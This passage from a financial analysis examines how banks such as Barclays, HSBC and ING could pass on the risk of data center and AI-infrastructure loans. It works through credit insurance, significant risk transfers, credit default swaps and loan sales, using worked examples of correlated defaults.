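Insurers have shown that they can provide this much credit cover to one customer. The World Bank's private-sector arm announced a $7 billion credit insurance facility with 22 insurers on 30 November, according to Shalal (2026), in *World Bank's Private Sector Arm Sets Up $7 Billion Credit Facility*. That averages $318 million per insurer. If 22 insurers shared $5 billion of Barclays' risk equally, each would take $227 million. But the World Bank arm lends to businesses in many industries and developing countries, while all the risk insurers took from Barclays would be in one sector.

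The total market also looks large enough. Banks in the IACPM survey had $192 billion of insured credit in June 2025, and $5 billion is less than 3% of that. Insurers' sector limits, which are mostly private, determine how much of the market is open to data centers. The table takes $192 billion as the market's size and shows how much cover insurers could still sell under different hypothetical limits.

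| Sector limit, as a share of all cover | Half used | 80% used | 95% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($9.6 billion) | $4.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% ($19.2 billion) | $9.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $1 billion |
| 15% ($28.8 billion) | $14.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $1.4 billion |

Barclays could find $5 billion of cover in only three of the nine cases. In the tightest of those three, it would take 86% of the remaining room, leaving little for HSBC or anyone else. The real market is probably somewhat bigger, because it includes banks outside the survey and has had more than a year to grow. But if insurers are as close to their limits as the Willis survey suggests, Barclays is more likely to get part of the cover than all of it.

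WTW's *Global CPRI Claims Review 2025* (2026) predicted that insurers would require more diligence on new transactions, even as the market's capacity grew. Barclays might persuade some insurers to cover another loan by showing them who the tenants are and how long their leases run, but this would not change how much data center risk those insurers already have.

### Why many of the loans could fail together

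Insurers limit their exposure to a sector because the loans in it can go bad for the same reason. Several data center loans could go bad, for example, if a large tenant ran into trouble. Oracle is the tenant for roughly $38 billion of construction debt in Texas and Wisconsin and also has ties to the $18 billion New Mexico project. An insurer with a limit of $50 million per borrower could cover that amount for each of three project companies in those states and have $150 million of exposure that depends largely on Oracle.

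Many loans also depend on the value of chips. If a new generation of GPUs made older ones much less valuable, the security behind those loans would lose value together, and the neoclouds that owned the older chips would earn less from renting them out. A fall in demand for AI computing would be worse, because neoclouds could lose customers while owners of empty buildings struggled to find new tenants. Lenders would probably also become more cautious, so even a company whose tenant still paid might be unable to refinance.

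Some risks are more local. A late grid connection in Texas does not make one in Ohio more likely, and one builder's bankruptcy may affect only a few sites. Covering many loans protects insurers well against problems like these.

Suppose insurers cover 20 loans, each with a 5% chance of default while the policies last. The chance that five or more default is about 0.3% if the defaults are independent, and higher if the loans share risks.

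Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump in AI. In a slump each loan has a 32% chance of default, and otherwise each has a 2% chance. The overall chance of default for any one loan is unchanged:

10% × 32% + 90% × 2% = 5%

But the chance of five or more defaults rises roughly 30-fold, to about 8%. An insurer that assessed each loan separately would miss this increase.

The loss on each default would probably also be larger in a slump, because lenders would be trying to sell data centers when few companies wanted one. Suppose insurers cover 60% of each $500 million loan, or $300 million. If lenders recovered 70% of each loan, five defaults would cost the insurers $450 million. If lenders recovered only 20%, the cost would be $1.2 billion, equal to 20 years of premiums at 1% a year on $6 billion of cover.

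Smaller policies do not solve this problem. With the same assumptions, an insurer's average loss in a slump is:

sector exposure × 32% × 80%

An insurer with $500 million of data center cover would lose an average of $128 million in a slump, whether it has sold ten policies of $50 million or 100 policies of $5 million. The smaller policies make its losses more predictable and limit the damage from one very bad borrower. To reduce the average loss, it has to cover less data center debt or choose safer loans. The sector limit therefore matters more to Barclays than the limit on any one loan.

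Todd Lynady, who heads WTW's credit risk team in North America, told Global Trade Review that insurers may try to spread their cover across borrowers and projects, with "a few hundred million here, a few hundred million there". Lynady also warned that the market was paying too little attention to the "stacking and clashing of risk". Three projects with different names and owners may look like separate risks even if they all depend on leases with the same tenant.

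Reinsurers are further from the loans and may find such links harder to spot. *US surety reinsurers absorb volatility as primaries profit* (Recamara, 2026) reported that reinsurers cannot always see the hyperscaler behind a data center risk. The article covered surety bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will finish its work, but a reinsurer of bank loans could have the same difficulty if insurers give it only the name of each project company.

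Marsh has been looking for ways to cover more loans despite the limits. Recamara reported in April that the broker was working on portfolio policies and "excess-of-loss" cover, under which insurers pay only for losses above an agreed amount. For example, Barclays could bear the first $500 million of losses on the 20 loans, and insurers the next $1 billion. The insurers could then lose at most $1 billion, instead of up to $6 billion if they covered 60% of every loan.

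If one loan defaulted and lenders lost 30% of it, Barclays would bear the whole $150 million. If five defaulted in a slump and lenders lost 80%, the total loss would be $2 billion, and Barclays and the insurers would each bear $1 billion. The insurers would therefore mainly be covering losses from a slump, the risk their sector limits are meant to control. Capital rules also treat a layered policy like this differently from one that covers a fixed share of each loan, so Barclays could not assume it would save the same amount of capital.

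### Insurance on the buildings, and life insurers' investments

Headlines about insurers and data centers often concern property insurance, which pays if a fire or storm damages a site but does not pay a bank when a tenant leaves. InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* refers to capacity for the risks of owning and building data centers, so the $15 billion figure does not show how much cover Barclays could buy for its loans.

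Property insurers also have capacity problems. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* estimates that the insurable value at a single location can reach $20 billion to $30 billion. Some large insurers will now take a few billion dollars of property risk on one data center, far more than the $50 million per loan assumed earlier. This is probably partly because a fire at one data center doesn't spread to data centers in other states, whereas a slump in AI could affect loans in many places at once.

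The two kinds of insurance can still compete for the same insurer's capacity. EMARKETER's *AI data centers test insurers’ capacity as complex coverage needs mount* cites AIG's chief executive, Eric Andersen, as saying that data centers need construction, cyber, property and liability cover and are pushing the industry to its limits. If an insurer sets one overall limit for data centers, its property policies could leave less capacity for insuring bank loans, and vice versa. A bank seldom knows how an insurer divides its limit.

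Life insurers also take on data center risk when they invest customers' premiums. They invest the money for decades, often in bonds and private loans, and some of it now finances AI. If a borrower defaults, the insurer loses money, but its loss does not protect a bank like Barclays. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) describes a March note in which three officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that borrowing kept off technology companies' balance sheets was increasing insurers' and private credit funds' exposure to hyperscalers.

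Outsiders may struggle to judge how risky these investments are. Companies that borrow mainly from private credit funds typically lack public ratings, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. A group that owns both a life insurer and a credit insurer could lose money on its investments and have to pay banks' claims in the same slump. A bank that checked only the credit insurer would underestimate that risk.

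### Could the risk come back to the banks?

Insurance moves risk out of the banking system only if the insurers can pay when many loans fail together. Barclays' loans alone probably would not threaten them. With $6 billion insured and the slump assumptions above, insurers would together lose about $1.5 billion on average. Split equally among 22 insurers, that is about $70 million each, which a large insurance group should be able to pay. Smaller specialists could have more trouble, particularly if they had sold similar cover to many other banks.

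Some of the risk could return to Barclays even if every insurer stayed solvent. A downgrade of the insurers from AA to A would raise the standard risk weight on the insured part from 20% to 50%. On $6 billion of cover, that would add $1.8 billion to Barclays' risk-weighted assets, perhaps just as losses on its uninsured loans were reducing its capital. Insurers might also refuse to replace policies that expired during a slump.

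The same companies may also be taking data center risk from banks in other ways, such as SRTs. *Insurers Want a Bigger Slice of the Bank Risk Transfer Boom* (Duarte, August 2026) reported that insurers wanted a larger share of the SRT market. A bank that bought a policy and another bank that arranged an SRT could therefore be relying on the same insurer.

The European Banking Authority has raised concerns that trouble could spread from insurers to banks, though not specifically because of data centers. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* notes that banks provide funding lines to the companies set up to borrow for AI projects. It warns that trouble could spread if those companies struggled to refinance, private credit funds pulled back or lenders called on guarantees. The paper is about AI borrowing outside technology companies' balance sheets, but an insurer with its own investments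 in AI debt could pass the same shock on to banks that relied on its policies.

No single insurer can see how much cover its rivals have sold on the same tenants, so supervisors are better placed to notice if the total becomes dangerous. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) monitors the possible build-up of risks that could spread through the financial system, and its *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026) is part of that exercise. For data centers, IAIS members would need to trace loans through project companies to their tenants, then add what insurers hold as investments.

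Insurers can reasonably point to the rules they operate under, as ICISA did, and to their long record of paying banks' claims. S&P's analysts expected data centers to have no near-term effect on insurers' credit ratings, partly because the amounts insurers keep after reinsurance are still modest. But that judgment was mostly about property and related cover, and the record of paid claims does not include a slump in AI.

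The sector limits are a better reason for confidence that insurers can pay claims. An insurer that turns down Barclays' next loan because it already has enough data center risk is more likely to be able to pay on the policies it has sold. If insurers raised their limits sharply to meet the banks' demand, Barclays could buy more cover but would have more reason to doubt that they could all pay in a slump.

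## Other ways banks pass on data center risk

If insurers will not cover enough of its loans, Barclays can also pay investors to take the first losses on a group of loans, buy credit default swaps, or sell the loans outright. By the autumn of 2026, all three options were getting harder or more expensive to use for AI debt.

### Significant risk transfers

In a significant risk transfer (SRT), the loans usually stay on the bank's books. Investors, often credit funds, take the first losses and usually cover 5% to 15% of the loan pool's value, according to now財經's *滙控擬藉兩宗SRT對沖546億企業貸款風險*, a November 2026 article in Chinese.

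Suppose the pool is $1 billion and investors agree to take the first 8% of losses. They hand over $80 million at the start, and the bank pays them interest on it. If a default costs the bank $15 million, the bank keeps $15 million of the investors' money and from then on pays interest on only the remaining $65 million. The investors get back whatever is left when the deal ends. The bank bears any losses above $80 million.

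Investors expect a high interest rate for putting up their money in advance. In November the Spanish bank BBVA was completing an SRT on about €4 billion of loans to medium-sized companies, at about 7.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate. At that rate, the $80 million in the example would cost the bank $5.8 million a year on top of the benchmark interest.

A data center SRT would probably cost more because the pool would contain fewer, larger loans. If the $1 billion consists of 20 loans of $50 million, two defaults with losses of 80% use up all the investors' money. With 1,000 loans of $1 million, it would take 100 such defaults. Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Cheyne Capital, told Tech Newsday that data center deals were "extremely concentrated" and carried significant construction risk, so investors would expect to be paid more. An SRT is seldom practical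 for a single large loan.

An SRT can free much more capital than insurance does, or much less. It frees capital only if the bank's supervisor accepts that investors have taken on a significant part of the risk. The bank then applies a new risk weight to the $920 million it still has at risk. The Basel standards allow a weight as low as 15%, which would reduce risk-weighted assets (RWA) from $1 billion to $138 million. But under the simplest Basel formula, a pool that starts with a risk weight of 100% would keep that weight on the $920 million, and RWA would fall by only $80 million. In that case, the bank would have to pay investors to take a larger share of the losses to free much capital.

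### The same losses under an SRT and a policy

The bank could instead buy policies that cover 60% of every loss on the same $1 billion pool. The table compares the losses the bank would bear in each case.

| Losses on the pool | Bank's share with the SRT | Bank's share with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% ($30 million) | $0 | $12 million |
| 12% ($120 million) | $40 million | $48 million |
| 20% ($200 million) | $120 million | $80 million |

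The SRT protects the bank better than insurance does until losses reach about $133 million, or 13.3% of the pool, where the two are equal. Beyond that, the bank bears all of each further dollar lost with the SRT but only 40 cents with insurance.

In the hypothetical AI slump from the previous section, 32% of data center loans default and lenders lose 80% of each defaulted loan. This pool would lose $256 million, of which the bank would bear $176 million with the SRT and about $102 million with insurance. In ordinary times, with 2% of loans defaulting and losses of 30% on each, the pool would lose $6 million. Insurance would leave the bank with $2.4 million of that, which it could easily pay out of its profits.

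Insurers are also most likely to have trouble paying in a slump. In this example they would owe about $154 million. If they paid only half of it, the bank would bear about $179 million, slightly more than with the SRT. The bank would therefore be better off with insurance unless the insurers failed to pay about half or more of what they owed.

The yearly costs are similar on these assumptions. A 1% premium on $600 million of cover is $6 million, and the SRT costs $5.8 million at BBVA's price. Neither price is a quote for data center loans.

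### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap (CDS) is a traded contract that pays out if a named company defaults. Suppose a bank has lent Oracle $100 million and buys the same amount of protection at 2.88%, or $2.88 million, a year. If Oracle defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the bank $60 million.

The payment depends on the price of Oracle's bonds after the default, not on the bank's own loss. So the bank doesn't have to document a claim or wait until it has recovered what it can, but it may receive more or less than it loses. The seller doesn't put up the $100 million in advance, but the two sides usually exchange collateral as the price of protection changes.

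Credit default swaps (CDS) trade mainly on large companies that have issued many bonds. Most single-project borrowers have no CDS trading on them, so a bank that has lent to one can at best buy protection on the borrower's tenant or guarantor. That helps if the tenant goes bankrupt, but a solvent tenant can also stop paying rent.

In September, Oracle sent the developer of a New Mexico data center a force majeure notice, which is a claim that events outside a company's control excuse it from an obligation. Oracle wanted to postpone payments if the project ran late, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). If a bank had lent to the project and bought CDS on Oracle, the CDS would not pay out when the rent started late, because Oracle would not have defaulted on its debt.

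Leases can also let tenants leave. A hedge fund told the outlet it had turned down a data center deal because the other party could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late. A CDS on the tenant would not cover the loss from such a withdrawal either. It also would not reduce the capital the bank must hold for its loan to the project company, because the capital rules require protection on the borrower itself.

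Prices for protection on AI companies rose sharply in October 2026.

| Company | Yearly cost of five-year protection on $100 million of debt | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $2.88 million, then a record | 15 October |
| SoftBank | $4.24 million | 15 October |
| CoreWeave | About $10.4 million, after a peak above $11.4 million | 15 October |
| Meta | A record, but much lower than Oracle's | 15 October |

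The Oracle and SoftBank figures come from KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, which also reported record prices for Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia. The CoreWeave figures come from Owen (2026), *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*. Traders quote these prices in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so Oracle's was 288 and CoreWeave's about 1,038. Gavan Nolan, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, said 1,000 or more was generally a sign of distress. 金融界 reported that the price of protection on Oracle and Meta reached new records in the week of 19 October.

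At such prices, protection can cost more than the loan earns. CoreWeave's August loan pays 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark, or $5.5 million a year on $100 million, and a CDS on the same amount would cost nearly twice that. This comparison makes the loan look a little riskier than it is, because the loan is backed by chips and customer contracts. Still, a bank would need to be very worried about CoreWeave to buy protection at that price.

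A CDS can also make a bank's profits less steady, because the bank has to record changes in the contract's value as they happen, even if it records no change in the loan's value. If the price of Oracle protection fell from 2.88% to 1.88% soon after the bank bought it, the bank would report a loss of about $4 million on $100 million of cover, even though the loan had become safer.

### Turning a CDS price into a chance of default

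Investors often convert a CDS price into an implied default probability. If the yearly fee exactly matches the seller's average loss, then:

yearly chance of default = yearly price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

A common assumption is that creditors recover 40% and lose 60%. For Oracle, this gives 2.88% ÷ 60%, or a 4.8% chance of default each year. The chance of at least one default in five years is then:

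1 − (1 − 4.8%)⁵ ≈ 22%

The same calculation for CoreWeave gives 17.3% a year and about 61% over five years. That fits a press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026), which put the implied probability above 60%.

The implied probability of default depends heavily on how much creditors are assumed to recover. The same price would imply a five-year probability of about 50% if they recovered 20% from CoreWeave, and about 78% if they recovered 60%. Nobody knows how much they would recover, partly because it depends on what used chips would be worth.

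More importantly, the implied probability is not a forecast, because sellers charge more than their average loss to make up for the risk that several AI companies could default together. If sellers of protection on CoreWeave were charging twice their expected loss, the five-year chance of default would be about 36% instead of 61%. A rush to buy protection can also push up the price without any news about the company. DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that more investors were buying CDS on CoreWeave and Oracle in mid-October.

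The default probability implied by a CDS price also applies to the company as a whole, not to a single project. A project company that leases a data center to Oracle could default while Oracle was healthy, or keep paying its lenders while Oracle was restructuring its debts. Barclays' insurers can use the CDS price as a guide to how worried investors are about a tenant, but they still have to assess the lease, the site and the builder.

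### Selling the loans

A bank gets rid of a loan most completely by selling it. The buyer pays the bank, collects the interest and principal from then on, and bears any later loss. The loan no longer counts toward any of the bank's capital requirements or lending limits.

A bank that sells its loans gives up the interest and often accepts less than the borrower owes. If it sells $500 million of loans at 97 cents on the dollar, it loses $15 million immediately. Insuring 60% of them at 1% a year would cost $3 million a year, so the premiums would take five years to reach $15 million, but the bank would still bear 40% of any losses.

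A bank can't always sell a loan. The borrower may have a right to refuse the buyer, and it may prefer a bank it knows to a fund that could be less patient if construction runs late. The buyer of a partly drawn construction loan also has to provide the rest of the money whenever the developer is entitled to it, which is awkward for a fund that doesn't keep much cash. If the only problem is the borrower's consent, the bank may be able to sell a participation instead. The investor pays the bank up front and takes on the loan's payments and losses, while the bank remains the lender on paper.

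The Dutch bank ING reportedly tried a quicker kind of sale on 5 November 2026, when it put about a dozen data center loans, worth roughly $500 million in total, up for auction (Ehsan, 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*). Buyers had until 19 November to submit sealed bids. Banks usually sell loans quietly and one at a time, so an auction of a dozen is rare. ING has not confirmed the auction, and no prices were public by early December.

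The package included a $25 million share of a loan for the New Mexico site where Oracle had sent its notice. The site belongs to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Oracle had described construction there as "definitely on track" in a 10 September call. ING would lose only $2.5 million if it sold its share at 90 cents on the dollar, but the project's other lenders might then struggle to get a better price for theirs.

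The auction does not mean the loans are bad. Ehsan noted that nobody had called them impaired, and that a bank might sell loans to reduce its exposure to one industry or to free up capital. Barclays might buy insurance for the same reasons.

ING and the French bank Société Générale were together planning to sell up to $800 million of data center debt, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), published on 18 November. If that total includes ING's auction, Société Générale's part would be about $300 million. The newspaper linked the sales to fears of tighter regulation after the US midterm elections. The elections may have made the banks keener to sell, but they probably don't fully explain ING's sale, because its auction started only two days after the vote.

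### What other banks have done

Several large banks have looked for ways to pass on data center risk. Most reports describe talks or attempted sales, and none of the deals below is known to have been completed.

| Bank | Plan | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Insurance on project finance loans, some linked to AI | Discussed, October 2026 |
| HSBC | SRT on more than $1 billion of data center-linked loans | Discussed with investors, September 2026; still in preparation in late October |
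| Deutsche Bank | SRT, or bets against AI companies' shares | Discussed, November 2025 |
| JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and SMBC | Private debt sales and deals similar to SRTs | Discussed, May 2026 |
| JPMorgan and MUFG | Sale of roughly $38 billion of debt for sites leased to Oracle | Marketed for more than six months by May 2026 |
| JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs | Sale of a $5 billion loan to Volta, a neocloud | Marketed at a yield above 11%, October 2026 |
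| ING | Auction of about $500 million of loans | Marketed, November 2026 |
| Société Générale | Sale of data center debt, perhaps about $300 million | Planned, November 2026 |

HSBC is the closest comparison to Barclays because it has also approached insurers. In September, it was in preliminary talks with investors about the SRT, whose size and other terms could still change, according to now財經's *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*. Duarte and Baigorri reported that the bank was still working on the SRT in late October, and that its talks with insurers were at an early stage and might not lead to any deals.

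HSBC's finance chief, Pam Kaur, said that week that the bank was "not a big player at all" in American data center lending, and that the same was true in Asia. A bank with a small exposure may still want to hedge it because its limit for the sector is also small, or because it wants to take on new loans without increasing the total. HSBC's interest in hedging is not evidence that its data center loans are in trouble.

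In November HSBC was also planning two SRTs on about $7 billion of loans to large companies, $3 billion in the US and $4 billion in Asia-Pacific. now財經 did not describe them as data center loans, so they don't belong in the table.

Deutsche Bank's position is less clear. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the bank's executives had discussed an SRT and a bet against a group of AI-related shares. The bet would gain value if those shares fell, which could offset some loan losses, but it wouldn't pay out simply because one data center borrower defaulted. A year later, Duarte and Baigorri listed Deutsche Bank among the lenders making moves similar to HSBC's.

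American banks have a particular reason to consider SRTs and debt sales, because insurance does not reduce the capital they must hold. But Tech Newsday reported that SRTs are more common in Europe and described American banks as experimenting with how to structure them.

Banks have probably completed some AI-linked SRTs without much publicity. The investment firm Crescent Capital expected banks to issue about $45 billion of SRTs in 2026, a record, with especially strong growth in those that hedge AI-related assets. Crescent invests in SRTs, so it has an interest in the market's success. AI assets were still a small part of the SRT market in September, so strong growth could mean only a few deals.

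### A credit market "getting jammed"

Pablo Salame of Citadel may have had an interest in calling the credit market "jammed", because Citadel invests in credit and can profit when anxious banks sell cheaply. But people on the other side of these deals described the same difficulty.

The head of technology lending at a large European bank told 金融界 that the bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. Selling debt or transferring its risk could take five months, which delayed new loans. At that pace, a bank can reuse the same lending capacity only a little more than twice a year.

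Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities (a separate trading firm with the same founder as Citadel), suggested that buyers were scarce because so much AI debt depends on the same few strong companies. The hard part may now be finding investors willing to take on more risk tied to those companies, rather than finding one of them to back a loan. Insurers that have reached their limits for the sector have much the same problem.

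Likely buyers of the loans were also becoming choosier. The investment firm KKR was avoiding remote data centers because it feared they would be hard to reuse after their leases ended, and its rival Carlyle had passed up several recent deals. At least 18 data center financings in the high-yield bond and leveraged loan markets yielded 10% or more. Even the highest-rated data center bonds yielded nearly 7%, up from less than 5% at the start of the year.

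That rise makes older loans harder to sell. Suppose a bank holds a $100 million loan that pays a fixed 5% for five more years, with all the principal due at the end. A buyer who wants 7% would pay only about $92 million for it, even if the borrower's prospects had not changed. Most bank loans have floating rates and lose less value when benchmark rates rise, but they also sell at a discount if buyers demand a wider margin.

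Investors were still willing to lend to AI companies, but on better terms for themselves. Technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October, and Oracle priced $20 billion of shares and bonds on 3 November. A bank that made its loans on the old terms can be almost as badly off as if it had no buyers for them.

### Why a bank might still choose insurance

Barclays has not said why it approached insurers. Unfamiliarity with SRTs is unlikely to be a reason, because the bank has arranged many of them on its loans to companies. The next table compares what each method would do for a $1 billion pool with a risk weight of 100%, using the SRT and policies from the earlier example and A-rated insurers.

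| | SRT on the first 8% | Insurance on 60% | Sale of every loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWA freed | $80 million to $862 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Fall in the most the bank could lose | $80 million | $600 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost | $5.8 million or more | $6 million | Lost interest, plus any discount at the start |

If Barclays is trying to stay within a sector limit, insurance would probably suit it much better than an SRT. On $10 billion of loans, an SRT on the first 8% would cut Barclays' maximum possible loss by $800 million, while policies covering 60% would cut it by $6 billion. If capital is the main concern, an SRT might free more of it. Barclays' decision to approach insurers is therefore weak evidence that it is trying to stay within a sector limit. It could also be preparing an SRT, and the capital saved would depend on how it calculates its risk weights.

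Loan size may also favor insurance over SRTs, because SRT investors dislike pools that depend on a few big borrowers, while a bank can insure large loans one at a time. Banks can't buy CDS on most project companies, and CDS on those companies' tenants don't cover construction delays or canceled leases.

Insurance would also let Barclays avoid an immediate loss and keep its clients, because it would remain the lender. A bank that sells its share of a developer's loan may have a harder time winning work on the developer's next bond sale.

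Price could be another reason for Barclays to choose insurance. CDS and bond prices respond to bad news within minutes, while a bank and its insurers negotiate premiums privately over weeks. Barclays might have hoped to agree on terms before premiums caught up with the market. But insurers can see the same CDS prices, and those that can take on little more data center risk don't need to offer low premiums.

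Barclays could combine methods by putting its smaller loans into an SRT, insuring the large ones that would make the pool too concentrated, and selling some of those that insurers refused to cover. The remaining loans would probably be those that depend on the most common tenants, and Barclays would have to sell them at a low price or keep the risk.
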